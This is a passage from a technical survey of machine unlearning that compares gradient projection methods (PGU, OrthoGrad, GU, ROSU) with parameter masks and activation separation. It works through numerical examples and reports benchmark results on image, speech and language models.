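The retain gradient is an average over examples, so a step that leaves the average loss unchanged can still change individual losses. Suppose the retain gradient in the earlier example, (1, 1, 0), is the average of two training examples' gradients, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The projected step (1, −1, 2) raises the first training example's loss by 2 and lowers the second's by 2.

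To protect both, the projection must remove every component in the subspace that their gradients span. Let the columns of a matrix Q be k perpendicular vectors of length one that span this subspace. Then

g_f⊥ = g_f − Q Qᵀ g_f

Algorithms such as QR decomposition and Gram–Schmidt compute Q from the raw gradients. Q is needed because the raw gradients usually overlap, and subtracting the component along each one would remove the overlap more than once. In the example, the subspace contains every direction that changes only the first two weights, so the projected step is (0, 0, 2).

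| Step | Forget loss | Average retain loss | First retain example | Second retain example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, (3, 1, 2) | +14 | +4 | +6 | +2 |
| Projected against the average, (1, −1, 2) | +6 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Projected against both, (0, 0, 2) | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each added direction protects more of the retain set but shrinks the forgetting step. A third retain example with the gradient (0, 0, 1) would reduce that step to zero.

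### From continual learning to Projected-Gradient Unlearning

Orthogonal gradient projection comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods that restrict each new update to directions orthogonal to what earlier tasks need. One of these is orthogonal gradient descent, which Farajtabar and colleagues proposed in 2020. In unlearning, the retain set replaces the earlier tasks, and forgetting is the new task.

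Hoang, Rana and colleagues, in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this approach to image classifiers in 2024 with Projected-Gradient Unlearning (PGU). PGU protects the main directions of the inputs that each layer receives from the retain set. If a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔW x = 0 for such an input x, the layer's output for x stays the same. When training ends, the developer collects the layer's inputs for all the training data as the columns of a matrix R and stores the main directions of R Rᵀ with their sizes. When a deletion request arrives, the method needs only the forget set, whose inputs form R_f:

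R_r R_rᵀ = R Rᵀ − R_f R_fᵀ

The leading directions of this difference form the protected subspace. Hoang and colleagues keep enough of them to account for 90% or 95% of the total size of all directions, depending on the network.

Projecting against layer inputs gives stronger protection in one respect than projecting against loss gradients. If the subspace covered every retain-set input at every layer, the network's outputs on the retain set would not change, however large the step. But full coverage could freeze a layer. For example, a first layer that reads 3-by-3 patches of colour pixels has inputs with only 27 entries, and ordinary photographs vary in all 27 directions, so the projection would remove any update to that layer's weights.

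In the main experiment, Hoang and colleagues used PGU to make a CIFAR-10 classifier unlearn 500 pictures of one class. The error on those pictures was then 9.9%, compared with 9.3% for a retrained model. Test error was 9.9% with PGU and 9.8% with retraining. PGU took 88 seconds and retraining took 1,021. The researchers used validation accuracy to decide when to stop, which partly explains the close match on the forget set. The low test error is better evidence, because PGU reached it without any retain data. The AUC of a membership inference attack fell from 0.64 to 0.53, close to chance.

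### OrthoGrad

OrthoGrad protects the gradient of every example in a retain batch. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (*Go Beyond Your Means*, March 2025) designed it for developers who have only a small part of the original training data and need it to provide as much protection as possible.

OrthoGrad starts from the set of weights at which every retain example keeps its original loss. If a network has d weights and N retain examples, and the retain gradients are linearly independent throughout this set, the set is a smooth surface with d − N dimensions. At each point, the directions along the surface are exactly those orthogonal to all N gradients. Following the surface would require the gradients of the whole retain set at every step, so OrthoGrad uses one batch at a time and computes Q, an orthonormal basis for the span of that batch's gradients, by QR decomposition. It then combines the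 projected ascent step with an ordinary training step on the retain batch, and confines both to low-rank adapters.

The main test of per-example protection made a speech recognition model, Whisper-Tiny, unable to transcribe one speaker. The table gives the share of words the model got wrong, averaged over five speakers, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Version | New recordings of the forgotten speaker | Other speakers (test set) |
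|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1% (6.4) | 11.1% |
| Average gradient | 64.3% (35.5) | 29.4% (14.1) |
| Per-example gradients | 96.4% (7.0) | 26.9% (0.6) |
| Average gradient, adapters | 63.3% (35.4) | 41.2% (25.7) |
| Per-example gradients, adapters | 81.2% (24.0) | 16.4% (0.3) |
| Full OrthoGrad | 98.5% (3.3) | 14.0% (0.6) |

Without adapters, protecting each example hardly changed the average error on other speakers, but it made the outcome far more predictable. Adding adapters reduced that error more, but only when each example was also protected.

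Shamsian and colleagues tested methods for unlearning 5,000 random ImageNet images from a ResNet-18, using a retain set of 10,000 images. They stopped each method once forget accuracy fell to about the original model's test accuracy of 69.8%. OrthoGrad kept a test accuracy of 67.6%, while plain gradient ascent kept 62.5%. When the forget set was a whole class, however, SSD kept a higher test accuracy (69.1%) than OrthoGrad (67.3%).

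### GU and its equivalence theorem

Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU), which first appeared in November 2025, includes a theorem about which steps are safe for the retain set. The theorem allows step length to be measured with a different scale for each weight, as some optimisers in effect do. A symmetric positive definite matrix H sets these scales and defines the inner product ⟨u, v⟩_H = uᵀHv. The gradient in this geometry is H⁻¹g, where g is the ordinary gradient.

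Suppose that the loss of every retain example is differentiable, and let T be the subspace spanned by the vectors H⁻¹g for all the retain examples. The theorem states that two conditions on a step Δ are equivalent:

- Δ is orthogonal to T under the inner product ⟨·, ·⟩_H.
- The first-order change in the summed loss is zero for every finite collection of retain examples.

The first-order change in one example's loss is g · Δ, which equals ⟨H⁻¹g, Δ⟩_H. If Δ is orthogonal to T, this change is zero for each example and so for any sum of examples' losses. Conversely, a collection may contain a single example, so under the second condition Δ must be orthogonal to each of the vectors that span T. If only the average retain loss had to stay unchanged, Δ would only need to be orthogonal to the average gradient.

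Reversing the forget gradient's projection and scaling it to length one gives the step that lowers the forget loss most, to first order, among all steps in the safe set with length at most one. This step is unique unless the projection is zero. It is also the steepest safe step for the joint objective L_f + αL_r, since the retain term doesn't change. The result assumes that H stays fixed during the step and that the developer knows the whole retain subspace. It doesn't cover steps that lower the retain loss. Those steps might reduce the joint objective more, so GU adds the retain gradient back.

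The matrix H cancels out of g · Δ, so it affects which safe step is steepest but not which steps are safe. Suppose that in the three-weight example H has 1, 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so that movement in the second weight counts for more. The steepest safe direction for ascent changes from (1, −1, 2) to (1, −1, 5), and both leave the retain loss unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also write the theorem with ordinary gradients in place of H⁻¹g. The two versions are not equivalent in general, although Zhou and colleagues treat them as interchangeable. With this H, the second version would accept the step (4, −1, 0), which raises the retain loss by 3.

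GU's algorithm protects far fewer directions than the theorem requires. It measures how far the model's output probabilities on a small retain batch have moved from the original model's, and takes the gradient of that divergence. It adds this gradient to the basis if enough of it lies outside the span of the directions already there, and the basis can hold only a fixed number of directions. It does this separately for each weight matrix whose gradient it projects, and it applies projection only to the last few blocks of the network, the final normalisation layers and the output layer. In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning methods for language models on TOFU, and the model's ability to reproduce retain-set text improved in 66 of 72 settings.

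### ROSU and projection inside a min-max step

*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, May 2026) introduces Retain-Orthogonal Surrogate Unlearning (ROSU), which uses the projection to choose where to measure the retain loss. ROSU builds on Unlearning-Aware Minimization (UAM), which temporarily moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. UAM then computes the retain gradient at this temporary point and uses it to update the original weights. This trains the model to do well on the retain set even after a forgetting step.

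If θ is the angle between g_f and g_r, the temporary move itself changes the retain loss by about ρ‖g_r‖ cos θ. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the retain step must first undo this. ROSU instead moves the weights by

δ = ρ g_f⊥ / ‖g_f⊥‖

which is the steepest move of that length with no first-order effect on the retain loss. It protects a single direction, the average gradient of a retain batch. The update then combines a lasting step along δ, which does the forgetting, with a retain step based on the gradient at the temporary point.

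The table shows the results of removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. The last column is the sum of the three accuracy gaps from the retrained model.

| Method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Total gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.99% | 95.11% | 94.38% | 0 |
| UAM | 99.79% | 96.25% | 93.29% | 2.43 |
| OrthoGrad | 99.97% | 94.81% | 92.65% | 2.05 |
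| GU | 98.60% | 98.77% | 92.96% | 6.47 |
| ROSU | 99.84% | 95.13% | 94.29% | 0.26 |
| ROSU, retain step only | 99.91% | 99.66% | 94.68% | 4.93 |
| ROSU, forgetting step only | 1.41% | 0.32% | 2.11% | 285.64 |

ROSU had the smallest total gap in all six of the paper's image settings, which covered random and class removal on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, UAM came slightly closer to retraining on privacy. A membership inference attack labelled 11.6% of the forget set as non-members after retraining, 8.0% after UAM and 7.9% after ROSU. The comparison with OrthoGrad and GU is uneven because Cai and colleagues ran both without momentum or weight decay, which ROSU's retain step used, and ran GU without its per-weight scales. On TOFU, ROSU scored 0.58 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and utility, compared with 0.54 for RMU and 0.61 for a model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

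Projection alone did not protect the retain set, whether or not the forget set was a whole class. In the last row of the table, each forgetting step was orthogonal to the gradient of a retain batch, but without the retain step the classifier ended up with a retain accuracy of 1.41%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. When the forget set was a whole class, the same test left retain accuracy at 87%.

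### Projecting always or only on conflict

Forgetting can occasionally help the retain set, and projection removes that benefit. Suppose the forget gradient in the three-weight example were (−1, −1, 2). The raw ascent step would raise the forget loss by 6 and lower the retain loss by 2. Projection would change the step to (0, 0, 2), which raises the forget loss by only 4 and leaves the retain loss unchanged.

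Some methods avoid this waste by projecting only if the step would raise the retain loss. The rule comes from gradient surgery, a technique for training one network on several tasks at once, and Cai and colleagues list FALCON among the unlearning methods that follow it. PGU, OrthoGrad and ROSU always project. This gives up some useful steps, but it avoids estimating from a small retain batch whether a step helps. Such an estimate is noisy, so a step that seems to help the retain set may damage it.

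The two rules may often give the same result, because ascent on the forget set tended to raise the retain loss in every setting that Cai and colleagues measured. The tendency was weak when they removed a whole class and strong when they removed random pictures or TOFU authors. Their experiments don't show which rule is better, because the baseline they name after gradient surgery projects at every step, unlike the original method.

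GU's algorithm can restore some of the components that projection removes. By default, the restored part can be up to half as long as the step that remains after projection. Zhou and colleagues intend to restore only the components that lower the retain loss, but the rule as printed selects those that raise it. It restores a component if the forget gradient g_f and the retain gradient have opposite signs along its direction. The algorithm descends both losses, so it steps against g_f, which raises the retain loss in such a direction. The rule would be correct if g_f were the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy, because gradient ascent steps along that gradient.

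### Curvature and longer steps

Orthogonality removes only the first-order term in the expansion. If the curvature of the retain loss never exceeds M along a step, a projected step Δ can still change the retain loss by up to M‖Δ‖²/2. In the three-weight example, if the curvature is 1 in every direction, the projected step raises the retain loss by 3η², while the raw step raises it by 4η + 7η².

| Step size η | Retain loss, raw step | Retain loss, projected step |
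|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.0407 | +0.0003 |
| 0.1 | +0.47 | +0.03 |
| 1 | +11 | +3 |

The advantage shrinks from a factor of more than 100 to less than four. Methods recompute the retain gradient during unlearning, but small curvature effects can still add up over thousands of steps. An adaptive optimiser can also rescale the step after projection, so that it is no longer orthogonal to the retain gradient.

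Projection protects least where the retain gradient is close to zero. A well-trained classifier may fit its retain set almost perfectly, so the gradient is tiny and its direction depends heavily on the batch. At an exact minimum, no small step changes the retain loss to first order, and all the damage comes from curvature. GU has this problem at the start of unlearning, when the current and original models agree. The divergence it uses and the gradient of that divergence are then both zero, so GU has nothing to project against until the model has changed.

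### Directions that the retain sample misses

A developer computes the protected directions from a sample of the retain set, so a step that is safe for the sample may not be safe for the rest. Before unlearning began, Cai and colleagues projected forget gradients against retain batches of different sizes and measured how far the results were from orthogonal to the full retain gradient. The error shrank as the batch grew from 128 examples to 8,192. In training with random forget sets, smaller retain batches also led to lower retain accuracy.

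The problem is worse when the retain sample comes from a different source than the training data. Shamsian and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and gave OrthoGrad a retain set of ImageNet pictures from the same ten classes. Unlearning random CIFAR-10 pictures reduced test accuracy from 82.0% to 68.4%. This was slightly better than the other methods that forgot a comparable amount, but a loss of almost 14 points is far from the ideal of leaving the retain set unchanged.

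Protecting more directions should help in principle, but the evidence is mixed. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, GU reached the same level of forgetting with one, eight and 32 directions, and model utility differed by at most 0.01. For ROSU on CIFAR-100, protecting two, four or eight single-example gradients gave total gaps of 0.31, 0.48 and 0.18 points, compared with 0.67 for one average gradient. All three did better than the average gradient, but the gap did not shrink steadily as the number grew. Protecting individual examples mattered most clearly in OrthoGrad's speech experiment.

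### Room to forget

How much projection slows forgetting depends more on how much of the forget gradient lies in the unprotected directions than on how many of those directions there are. A large language model has billions of weights, so many directions remain even after a few thousand are protected. When the retain gradient is the only protected direction, projection multiplies the rate of forgetting per unit of step length by sin θ, where θ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.5, 87% of the rate remains, but at a cosine of 0.99 only 14% remains. A longer step can compensate, but the curvature term grows with the square of the step length. At a cosine of 0.99, restoring the original amount of forgetting per step requires a step about seven times as long, which makes the curvature term about 50 times as large.

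If the forget gradient lies entirely inside the protected subspace, no step can both forget and leave the retain losses unchanged to first order. Hoang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used PGU to undo label poisoning, in which an attacker had swapped labels such as "cat" and "dog". The model had to unlearn the wrong labels and classify the same pictures correctly, so forgetting and retaining required changes in the same directions. They expected plain projection to compromise the unlearning, so they used a less restrictive version in the last layer. With half of the training labels wrong, this raised test accuracy from 45.4% to 83.1%, compared with 86.9% for a model trained only on the correctly labelled half.

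### Storage and computing costs

A gradient has one entry for every trainable weight. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes to store at two bytes per entry, and a basis of 32 gradients takes 448 gigabytes.

Projecting gradients for only a small part of the model reduces the computation, time and memory needed. In Shamsian and colleagues' tests on a vision transformer, adapters cut the number of trainable weights from 86 million to 884,000 and the computation for each step by 40%. OrthoGrad still took 2,657 seconds to unlearn randomly chosen images, compared with 1,105 for GDR-GMA, a method that projects against average gradients. GU keeps few directions and projects gradients in only some layers, so it added at most 3% to the running time and less than 5% to peak memory on Llama-3.2-1B.

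PGU stores directions in a layer's input space instead of whole gradients. In its small image networks, these inputs usually had fewer than 1,000 entries. Zhou and colleagues consider such methods too resource-intensive to use on language models, whose layers are several thousand entries wide. Storage alone does not seem to rule them out, since a matrix for inputs with 4,096 entries takes about 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry. But a developer would need a matrix for every distinct set of layer inputs, and would have to factorise them all again whenever the retain set changed.

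## How do the three approaches compare?

A mask and a gradient projection both remove part of the forgetting step. Activation separation acts earlier, by changing the loss that produces the step.

### One frame for all three

Parameter selection takes the step M g_f, where M is the diagonal matrix with the mask m on its diagonal. Gradient projection takes the step (I − QQᵀ) g_f, where the columns of Q are the protected directions. The matrices M and I − QQᵀ are equal when the columns of Q are the coordinate axes of the frozen weights. So a mask is a projection that can remove only whole coordinate axes, one for each frozen weight. Gradient projection gets its directions from data, and each direction usually involves many weights.

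*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) shows how activation separation fits in, by writing RMU, gradient ascent and NPO in one form. By the chain rule, the forget gradient is

g_f = average over the forget set of J(x)ᵀ r(x)

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the activation h(x) with respect to the weights, and the residual r(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation. RMU's residual is 2(h − cu). In the earlier example, with the forget activation at (2, 1) and the target at (6, 8), it is (−8, −14), and it shrinks as the activation nears the target. The residual of gradient ascent starts near zero, because the model already fits the forget set, and grows as the model forgets. A mask or a projection can only delete parts of the gradient that the loss supplies.

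The two kinds of deletion differ in the three-weight example, where the forget gradient is (3, 1, 2) and the retain gradient is (1, 1, 0). A mask that keeps the two largest forget entries gives the step (3, 0, 2).

| Ascent step | Forget loss | Retain loss | Damage per unit of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, (3, 1, 2) | +14 | +4 | 0.29 |
| Mask keeping the two largest entries, (3, 0, 2) | +13 | +3 | 0.23 |
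| Mask keeping only the third weight, (0, 0, 2) | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection, (1, −1, 2) | +6 | 0 | 0 |

The first mask keeps nearly all of the forgetting and three quarters of the damage. The only mask that forgets without damage updates just the third weight. A rule like SSD's would tend to select that weight because its retain gradient is zero. Projection forgets faster than that mask because it can move the first two weights in opposite directions, so their effects on the retain loss cancel.

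For any mask, a small ascent step raises the forget loss in proportion to Σ m_i g_f,i² and the retain loss in proportion to Σ m_i g_f,i g_r,i. A random mask that leaves half of the weights trainable halves both sums on average, so the ratio of retain damage to forgetting stays the same. A saliency mask keeps most of the first sum, but it improves the ratio only if the frozen weights account for a larger share of the second sum than of the first. This is consistent with Habbati and colleagues' finding that saliency masks did no better than random ones.

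A mask also restricts the retain step, whereas the projection P in the update rule acts only on the forget gradient. In the example, a step against the retain gradient lowers the retain loss at a rate of 1² + 1² = 2 without a mask, but at a rate of 1 when the mask freezes the second weight.

Some methods lie between these two approaches. *SEMU* (2025) confines the update to a small subspace of each layer's weights. It finds this subspace using singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into ranked pairs of input and output directions. This is still a form of selection, but of directions instead of single weights. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) also selects singular directions, and proves that if the forget and retain objectives conflict strongly along one direction, a small movement along that direction alone must worsen one of them. Projection can avoid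 the conflict by combining movements along several directions, as it does with the first two weights in the example.

### How activations determine gradient conflict

The dot product g_f · g_r measures how much forgetting and retaining conflict. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), it also determines the minimum drop in retain performance for a given amount of forgetting. In a linear layer, this dot product depends directly on the activations.

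Suppose the layer computes s = Wa from an input activation a, and let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to s, called the output error. A small change in the weight W_ij changes s_i by a_j times as much, so the derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij is e_i a_j. The gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product e aᵀ. For one forget-set example and one retain-set example, the inner product of the gradients is

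⟨e_f a_fᵀ, e_r a_rᵀ⟩ = Σ_i Σ_j e_f,i a_f,j e_r,i a_r,j = (e_f · e_r)(a_f · a_r)

If two examples have orthogonal input activations at a linear layer, the dot product of their gradients for that layer's weights is zero whatever the backpropagated errors are, so the gradients don't conflict.

For example, suppose the activations are a_f = (2, 1) and a_r = (1, 2), and the errors are e_f = (1, −1) and e_r = (0.5, −0.5). The forget gradient then has rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the retain gradient has rows (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). Their inner product is 4, which equals the inner product of the errors, 1, times that of the activations, 4. If activation separation moves a_f to (2, −1), the inner products of the activations and the gradients both fall to zero.

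Moving activations far apart does not necessarily make them orthogonal. In the earlier RMU example, training moved the forget activation from (2, 1) to (5, 7) and the retain activation from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.2). The distance between them grew from 1.4 to 6.2, but their cosine rose from 0.80 to 0.99 and their inner product from 4 to 20.9. Activations in a real layer have thousands of entries, many of them negative, so their overlap may be much smaller. CLReg's loss is closer to what the identity requires because it directly lowers the cosine between forget-set and retain-set activations.

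The identity has several other limits:

- It applies to one layer, and the conflict in the whole network is the sum over all layers. RMU separates the activations leaving its chosen layer, which are the inputs to later layers. But RMU trains only that layer and the two before it, so most of the benefit would go to weights it doesn't change.
- In a language model, the gradient for a text is a sum over tokens, so the inner product includes every pair of a forget-set token and a retain-set token. Orthogonal averages don't make it zero.
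- A bias acts like an extra input that always equals one. In the numerical case, it leaves a conflict of 1 even after the activations become orthogonal.
- Many layers receive activations that are never negative. Two such vectors are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both, in which case a mask on the neurons would also avoid the conflict.

As with gradient projection, orthogonality also removes only the first-order effect, and any change to an earlier layer can make the activations overlap again.

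In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found a large overlap between the unlearning updates for different facts in a small language model. The update that unlearned "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 0.16 with the update for the same fact about France stated in Russian. The activations for different English facts were very similar, so unlearning one also affected the others.

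Sondej and Yang then compared two ways of filtering the French update, both using a third fact, about Rome, to estimate which parts of the update would do damage. They measured damage to the Spanish fact as a share of the desired effect on a paraphrase of the French one. This ratio was 33% when they removed single weights and 5% when they removed whole rows and columns. The damage falls along rows and columns because, by the identity, a large entry a_j in the input raises the gradient throughout column j, and a large error e_i raises it throughout row i. The comparison covers one fact in one weight matrix, and it tested masks, not projection against a retain gradient. In later work, however, Sondej and colleagues also found weight-gradient projection less selective than projection in activation space.

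Some projection methods take their protected directions from activations. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (2024) does this because a layer's gradients lie in the space spanned by its inputs. It uses SVD to find the main input directions for each class, then confines unlearning to directions outside the space of the remaining classes. This space stays fixed during unlearning, so the method computes it only once.

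### Strengths and failures side by side

| | Parameter selection | Activation separation | Orthogonal gradient projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Which weights can change | What the forget loss aims for | Which directions the forgetting step can take |
| Data needed | Forget set; SSD also uses importances stored for the whole training set | Forget set, and usually a retain set to hold activations in place | Forget set, with retain examples or stored directions |
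| Added cost per step | Almost none after scoring | Reference activations from the original model; CLReg adds 34–49% to training time | Retain gradients and the projection itself; at most 3% more time for GU, but far more for per-example gradients |
| Guarantee | Frozen weights keep their values | Usually none; BARRIER bounds the change over chosen regions | Protected losses stay the same to first order |
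| Typical failure | The chosen weights also serve the retain set | The information survives in the moved activations | Damage comes from curvature and unprotected directions |

None of the guarantees in the table concerns removal. Masks and projections also share a weakness: when either is used with an output-based forget loss, the method can succeed by changing the last layer. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* shows this for gradient ascent with a retain loss, assuming that the classes' average activations are evenly spaced and fixed. The forgotten class's weight vector ends up pointing directly away from that class's average activation, while the other classes' weight vectors tilt towards it. The classifier then assigns the forgotten class's pictures to other classes, though their activations still identify them.

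### Selection against a training-free projection

*pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting*, a paper at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, compares SalUn and SSD with a very simple edit called Machine Unlearning pH-Test (MUpHT). It collects a layer's inputs for the forget set, finds their leading directions U by SVD, and changes the weights once:

W ← W − W U Uᵀ

PGU keeps retain-set directions out of the update, whereas MUpHT removes forget-set directions from the weights, so the layer no longer responds to any input along them. This removal can harm performance on the retain set when forget-set and retain-set directions overlap. For example, if MUpHT removes the direction of (2, 1), the layer responds only to the (−0.6, 1.2) component of a retain activation of (1, 2), which has 60% of the original length.

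The table gives the gap from the retrained model in percentage points, averaged over forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and a membership inference score. All results are for ResNet-18.

| Forget set | SalUn | SSD | MUpHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Ten classes of CIFAR-100 | 1.43 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One class of Tiny ImageNet | 2.90 | 4.01 | 2.58 |
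| Random tenth of CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | – | 2.84 |

On Tiny ImageNet, MUpHT took about one second, SSD took 49 seconds and SalUn took 13 minutes. On CIFAR-100, MUpHT needed only one image to cut forget accuracy to 13%. When the forget set was a random tenth of the data, its features were highly entangled with those of the retain set. SalUn came closer to retraining in that test, even though the variant of MUpHT used there takes the retain set into account.

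The paper also plots the trade-off between forgetting and retained accuracy by varying a multiplier on MUpHT's correction. SalUn did well when partial forgetting was enough, but its accuracy on the retain and test sets fell sharply as forgetting approached 100%, while MUpHT's stayed stable. The researchers don't claim that MUpHT is better at every level of forgetting.

The two methods' settings match only in part. Each method used one set of hyperparameters for every class, chosen by grid search for the best average result. This may explain some of SalUn's decline, since SalUn often needs tuning for each class. SalUn also used the retain set and ten epochs of training, while the basic MUpHT used neither. For the random tenth, SalUn's gap of 1.15 points is the figure reported in the original SalUn paper, so the two methods may not have been run side by side.

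The researchers offer MUpHT as a quick diagnostic and, for class removal, apply it to the last layer. This leaves the activations entering that layer unchanged, so a linear probe would find the forgotten class as easily as before. MUpHT can still score close to retraining on all four of the benchmark's measures, so high scores on them don't show that a method has removed the class from the activations.

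### OrthoGrad's baselines

Shamsian and colleagues compared OrthoGrad with methods that act on weights and on activations. SSD represents parameter selection. DUCK and SCAR change activations by moving each forget-set activation towards the centre of the nearest other class, so including them tests displacement from old values rather than separation from the retain set. GDR-GMA projects against average gradients. The comparison did not include SalUn. The table adds these methods to the earlier ImageNet results for a ResNet-18.

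| Method | Random images, forget accuracy | Random images, test accuracy | One class, forget accuracy | One class, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 69.8% | 91.8% | 69.8% |
| SSD | 76.3% | 67.1% | 0% | 69.1% |
| DUCK | 67.2% | 61.9% | 0% | 61.4% |
| SCAR | 64.4% | 61.2% | 0% | 65.2% |
| GDR-GMA | 67.4% | 67.0% | 0.7% | 64.7% |
| OrthoGrad | 70.0% | 67.6% | 0.5% | 67.3% |

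For random images, the target forget accuracy was about 69.8%. SSD ended far from this target, so its test accuracy is not comparable with that of the other methods. Among the methods that reached the target, the two projection methods kept the most test accuracy. SSD's lead in forgetting a whole class fits how it works, because a class is more likely than a random sample to have weights that matter much more to it than to the rest of the data.

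The order changed on CIFAR-10. When the forget set was random images, SCAR and OrthoGrad both had a forget accuracy of about 81%, but SCAR kept a test accuracy of 78.9% and OrthoGrad 73.4%. When the forget set was a class, OrthoGrad kept a test accuracy of 74.9%, SCAR 72.5% and SSD 62.0%. So none of the three approaches was best throughout, even within one study. SCAR was also slow, taking 11,829 seconds to unlearn random images from a vision transformer, compared with 623 for SSD.

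These results can't be combined with those of the pH-Strips paper into one ranking. Shamsian and colleagues gave every method a small retain set and stopped at a target forget accuracy, while the pH-Strips paper gave SalUn the full retain set and scored each method against a retrained model.

For language models, Sondej and colleagues compared RMU with their own method, RepSelect, under better-matched conditions. RepSelect weakens the strongest directions in the rows and columns of the forget gradient, which is equivalent to weakening them in the activations and output errors. Each method had 30 tuning trials, and unlearning stopped when the model's predictions on ordinary text had shifted by a fixed amount. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on related material. Across fifteen combinations of model and dataset, the reduction in the probability of forgotten answers that remained after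 fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five baselines, one of which was RMU.

RepSelect also uses a different loss from RMU and adds a temporary adapter that draws out the unwanted behaviour. But without the step that weakens the strongest directions, it failed to forget within the same limit, so the choice of directions was essential. RepSelect takes those directions from the forget set, so its success is not direct evidence for projecting against retain gradients. FALCON's benchmark, also for language models, tests all three approaches combined.

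### Entanglement in the model

In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues described earlier, the most entangled of six models had about four times as much retain damage as the most disentangled ones under RMU and weighted gradient ascent. The RMU ratio needs caution because it compares two very small numbers. RMU's damage to the retain set was about a hundredth of that from the method that drives weights away from their original values. One of the more entangled models also did as well under RMU as the disentangled ones. The clearest evidence comes from weighted gradient ascent, where the models formed the same two groups as in the measurements of their activations.

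Overlap between the retain and forget sets had a much smaller effect on the method that trains on the retain set while maximising the distance from the original weights, though the error ranges overlapped. This method may have been less affected because it doesn't use a forget-set gradient.

Wybitul and colleagues also measured damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science, three fields closely related to biology that the retain loss did not cover. More disentangled models again did better under two of the methods, but the results for the third, RMU, were less clear. The study tested neither a mask nor a gradient projection, so it doesn't show how much disentanglement would help either one.

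*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) links entanglement to gradients more directly. A model groks when it suddenly begins to generalise long after fitting its training data. The correlation between forget and retain gradients fell from about 1 before grokking to about 0.45 after it, and unlearning became 40–90% more effective. If the correlation is treated as a cosine, removing the part of a step that lies along one retain gradient would preserve almost none of the step's forgetting before grokking and about 80% after it, at the same learning rate. The longer training also changed the model in other ways, so lower gradient overlap may not explain all of the improvement.

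### Forget data close to retained data

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied damage to the retained examples that most resemble the forget set in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad categories, then made it unlearn aquarium fish, one of the five classes in the category "fish". The other four classes of fish were the adjacent retain set, and the remaining 95 classes were the remote one. In a second experiment, RoBERTa-base, a small language model, classified sentences as toxic or normal. It had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, and had to unlearn those labels without misjudging normal sentences about the same group.

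The table gives accuracy on the training data. For the sentences, forget accuracy means agreement with the wrong labels.

| Method | Fish: forget | Fish: adjacent | Fish: remote | Sentences: forget | Sentences: adjacent | Sentences: remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.1% | 97.8% | 92.3% |
| SSD | 37.4% | 43.8% | 76.0% | 67.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| SalUn | 3.2% | 52.3% | 86.4% | 13.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
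| GDR-GMA | 4.9% | 31.9% | 96.1% | 20.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 12.0% | 88.9% | 92.7% |

On the fish, GDR-GMA protected the remote classes better than SalUn but the adjacent ones worse. Its average accuracy over all 99 retained classes was about 93.5%, compared with 85.0% for SalUn, even though GDR-GMA lost two thirds of the other fish. GDR-GMA projects against an average retain gradient, and adjacent fish have little influence on that average because they make up only 4% of the retain set. On the sentences, GDR-GMA protected the adjacent set much better than SalUn, though it also forgot less. These experiments therefore don't show that either masking or projection is generally safer for closely related data.

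Cheng and colleagues use projection to protect the forgetting. They first raise the forget loss while holding the remote loss steady, which damages performance on the adjacent set. To repair this damage, they then train on the adjacent set and project each step to be orthogonal to the forget and remote gradients. This keeps changes in the forget and remote losses to second order in the step size. For small enough steps, the adjacent loss falls unless its gradient lies entirely in the span of the other two.

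Ordinary projection failed at this repair stage. Accuracy on the forgotten fish climbed back to 18.9%, even though the average forget loss stayed steady. The average can stay steady while the losses on individual pictures change. If two forgotten pictures each have a loss of 5, and one falls to 0.1 while the other rises to 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model now classifies one of them correctly. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) addresses the same gap between losses and outputs by analysing how the interaction between forget and retain data affects the model's outputs.

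The remedy is to penalise changes in the whole distribution of forget losses. Cheng and colleagues sort the losses before and after the repair, pair them in order and measure the Wasserstein-2 distance:

W₂ = √(average of (a_i − b_i)²)

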